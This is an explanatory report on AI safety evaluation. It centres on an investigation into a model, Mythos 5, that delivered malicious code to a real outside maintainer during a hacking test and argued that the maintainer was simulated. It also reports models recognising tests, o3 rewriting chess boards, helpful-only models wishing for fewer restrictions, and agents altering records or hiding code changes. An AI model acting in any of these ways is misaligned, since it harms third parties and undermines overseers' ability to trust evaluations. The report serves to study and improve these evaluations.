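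An honest mistake doesn't explain these results well, because correcting it should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that three attacks went ahead despite the explicit ban. The other 22 did not, which shows that the model could respond to the summary's content. The results fit a rule like "use any method that nobody has explicitly forbidden", but this rule was devised to fit them and would need a test of its own.

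The replays are limited evidence about the rate. They all start from one transcript, after the model had already chosen its plan, so they show how persistent it was, not how often it would make such a plan. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The replays were simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been right.

#### Arguments that favored one conclusion

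The researchers also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But many human programmers use such assistants and keep these files. The file is about equally probable whether the maintainer is a human or an AI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

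Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors conclusions that let it continue the task. That is plausible, but Mythos 5 might also be too ready to call anything simulated, whether or not it helps. The replays can't separate these explanations, because in all of them, concluding that the maintainer was simulated also let the model continue the task.

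Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

### From one incident to a disposition

To test whether the behavior extends beyond the original run, the researchers created 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, a model faced a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target, after earlier attempts had failed. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined why it stopped in the other cases.

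| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

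This is good evidence that Mythos 5 has a disposition to attack outsiders during difficult hacking tasks, and that the July attack did not depend on something peculiar to one project. The researchers designed the scenarios to resemble the incident, so the 60% figure is not an estimate for hacking tasks in general. They also point out that they have no evidence about other kinds of work. A model with the rule "use any method that nobody has explicitly forbidden" might also break rules when it does someone's accounts, but these tests don't show that.

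The result for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently if it believed the target was real. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of its task, and AISI argues that evaluators shouldn't dismiss bad behavior just because a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation. OpenAI has also reported that a model showed suspicion of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

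Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the behavior may have come from training that rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked detailed information about the training. Someone with access to the training could test this hypothesis by training copies of a model with and without the suspected rewards and giving both sets the same scenarios.

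### Misalignment in helpful-only models

Researchers have tested training as a cause more directly in Anthropic's helpful-only models. Developers train such models to comply with every request, including harmful ones, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of these models were themselves somewhat misaligned. Anthropic had not intended this, and its staff were using the models to develop new ones without knowing about the misalignment.

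Researchers found the problem when they gave several helpful-only models ordinary alignment tests, including the eight selected questions from the insecure-code study. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wished for fewer restrictions, usually so it could help users better. The Sonnet 4.5 version had a different fault. It often refused harmful requests, and it often expressed regret after complying with one.

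These tests show that the misalignment occurred and measure its rate on particular questions. To study the cause, the researchers trained new helpful-only versions of three other models on examples of complying with harmful requests. These models also became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on. Control models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not show serious misalignment. Models that were also trained to have a coherent helpful-only character were less misaligned.

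The experiments support the claim that training a model to comply with harmful requests can make it misaligned, but they also show that the misalignment is avoidable. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, which showed no general misalignment, is further evidence that it is avoidable. The cause of the problem in Anthropic's helpful-only models is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from models they had trained themselves.

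The discovery also suggests that developers should test more than refusals in a helpful-only model. If they assume it differs from the released model only in what it refuses, they have no reason to test anything else.

### The case for stricter standards

A year before the incident, 12 researchers at AISI argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) that people who study misbehavior in AI models were drawing conclusions too easily. They compared research on "scheming", where a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

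The best-known anecdote from that research is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this as a new phrase, but the researchers had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated his requests for an orange.

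Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

They also criticize studies that lack suitable controls. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of a "hack" included moves that were merely unexpected, which might have been bad moves. The evidence of hacking was better for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

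A sinister story can also make an ordinary result look alarming. Suppose a model receives conflicting instructions to finish its work and to shut down, and sometimes follows the first. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between two dessert recommendations, which nobody would call a threat to humanity. They also object to words like "pretend" and "willing" when the evidence doesn't show that the model has the mental states those words imply.

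The Mythos 5 investigation meets these standards better than most of the work that Summerfield and colleagues criticize. The attack began in a real environment, and nobody had invented a story to provoke it. The researchers counted behaviors over hundreds of runs, compared several models and varied the information a model received. But "motivated reasoning" is the kind of mental term that Summerfield and colleagues warn about, and it needs the missing comparison to justify it.

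#### The cost of waiting

Critics could reply that strict standards take time to meet, and that a developer who waits for such strong evidence may release a dangerous model. Summerfield and colleagues agree that models change quickly, that including every possible control could delay a study until it no longer matters, and that researchers should sometimes publish preliminary results. But they reject the idea that evaluators should accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic. They think doing so leads to groupthink and damages the whole field's credibility.

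They are right that the severity of a possible harm doesn't affect how likely a model is to have a certain disposition. But the more severe the harm, the less likely the disposition has to be before it is worth acting on, which is why homeowners buy insurance against fires they think are unlikely.

### When precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model has a harmful disposition, L the expected loss if it does and the developer takes no precaution, C the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Without the precaution, the expected cost is p × L. With it, the expected cost is C + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is therefore worthwhile if

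p > C / (r × L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting a model's internet access would cost a developer $10 million in lost business. If the model has the disposition, leaving its access unrestricted would cause an expected $500 million of harm, and the restriction would prevent 80% of that. The restriction is then worth its cost if the probability that the model has the disposition is above 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%.

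| Probability of the disposition | Expected cost without restriction | Expected cost with restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $11 million |
| 2.5% | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $60 million |

At a probability of 10%, the disposition probably doesn't exist, but the restriction still saves an expected $30 million. At 1%, the restriction costs more than it is expected to save. If the loss were $100 million, the threshold for imposing the restriction would rise to 12.5%, so people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about a precaution because they estimate the size of the loss differently.

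Collecting better evidence can be cheaper than either option. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the model has the disposition, and a one-day test costs $1 million, detects the disposition 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If the developer restricts the model only after an alarm, the expected cost is $16.8 million, compared with $20 million for restricting the model at once. The $16.8 million consists of $1 million for the test, $1.8 million for restrictions, $9 million for harm that the restrictions fail to prevent and $5 million for harm when the test misses the disposition.

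If L is large enough, the calculation will justify any precaution even when the probability is tiny, so both numbers need support. A search that produces five false alarms for every thousand probes could also lead to five pointless restrictions, and repeated false alarms may make people ignore a real alarm. Evaluators should include both effects in C, which then covers the concern of Summerfield and colleagues about credibility.

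UK AISI took precautions before it understood why Mythos 5 had attacked. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI resumed most testing about two months later, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, and published its study of why the model had attacked three weeks after that. The precautions were sensible even if the attack was an honest mistake, because a model that attacks real people by mistake can still hurt them.

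### When good behavior is weak evidence

Evaluators can also conclude too much from good behavior that everyone expected. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios. But GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mainly practical barriers, so it might go further if an attack were easier.

Opus 5.5 usually stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't settle the question.

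How strongly a pass counts as evidence of safety depends on how often an unsafe model would recognize the test. Suppose a safe model passes any scenario with a probability of 0.99. A second, unsafe model always passes when it recognizes a test and passes half the time when it doesn't. If the second model recognizes 90% of tests, it passes with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it recognizes 2%, it passes with a probability of 0.51.

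| Share of tests recognized | Likelihood ratio for one pass | Likelihood ratio for ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1.9 | about 760 |

Ten passes are strong evidence of safety if the model rarely recognizes a test, but almost no evidence if it usually does. The last column assumes that the scenarios are independent. If they share a feature that reveals they are tests, further passes provide even less evidence.

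It is hard to measure how often a model recognizes a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Summerfield and colleagues warn against treating such answers as proof that a model knew it was in a test. A model may be able to classify a conversation when asked without using that ability during the task. The 45% may therefore be too high, and the 2% may be too low because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behavior.

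Three months before the incident, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by the four models tested. UK AISI called this encouraging but cautioned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. The incident does not contradict the study's finding, because the study tested different behavior.

Good behavior is better evidence when the test is very different from the training. Anthropic trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. In a separate test, the model had to handle such dilemmas itself while using software tools, and its rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. The training contained only conversations, so practice on the test can't explain this.

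Even a score of zero covers only the situations tested. After Anthropic greatly reduced misbehavior in its original blackmail scenarios, researchers writing on its alignment blog explored other simulated workplaces and found new failures, such as agents altering records or hiding code changes.

### A procedure for evaluators

Evaluators can avoid many of these mistakes by following the same steps for every unexpected model behavior. They have to take the first step before they observe the behavior.

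1. Record forecasts. Before a test, write down which behaviors would matter, how often they should occur and how probable they are under each hypothesis. If AISI had forecast that Mythos 5 would act against real people in under 1% of runs, nine cases in 43 would have been clear evidence against whatever assumptions led to that forecast.

2. Preserve the first finding. Save the full transcript, the exact model version, the prompts and the settings, and note how many other runs there were. AISI could replay the attack only because it had the transcript. Its researchers also replaced some misleading words in the model's summary, such as "persona", and said so, which lets readers consider whether the change affected the results.

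3. List rival explanations. Include the dull ones, such as a software fault, a badly worded instruction or an honest mistake, and leave some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of. State what each one implies about other situations.

4. Check the training data. Look for examples of the same behavior and for rewards that might have encouraged it. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's help with this. If they can't get it, they should say that the training cause is unknown.

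5. Derive a discriminating test, meaning one for which the remaining explanations imply different results. For Mythos 5, evaluators could set a task that the model may finish only with a real person's approval, and have an obviously automated account offer that approval. A model that favors convenient conclusions should argue that the account belongs to a real person. A model that is too ready to see simulations should say that it does not.

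6. Run the test on fresh inputs and seeds. Use new scenarios, run each one several times, and train new models if the claim is about training. Evaluators should decide on the number of runs and the scoring in advance.

7. Report failures. Include the runs in which nothing happened, the forecasts that were wrong, the tests that the evaluators abandoned and the explanations that did not survive. State separately how strong the evidence is for the occurrence, the rate, the disposition and the training cause. If the evaluators recommend a precaution, they should give the probability and the costs behind it, so that a reader who disputes one of those numbers can redo the calculation.
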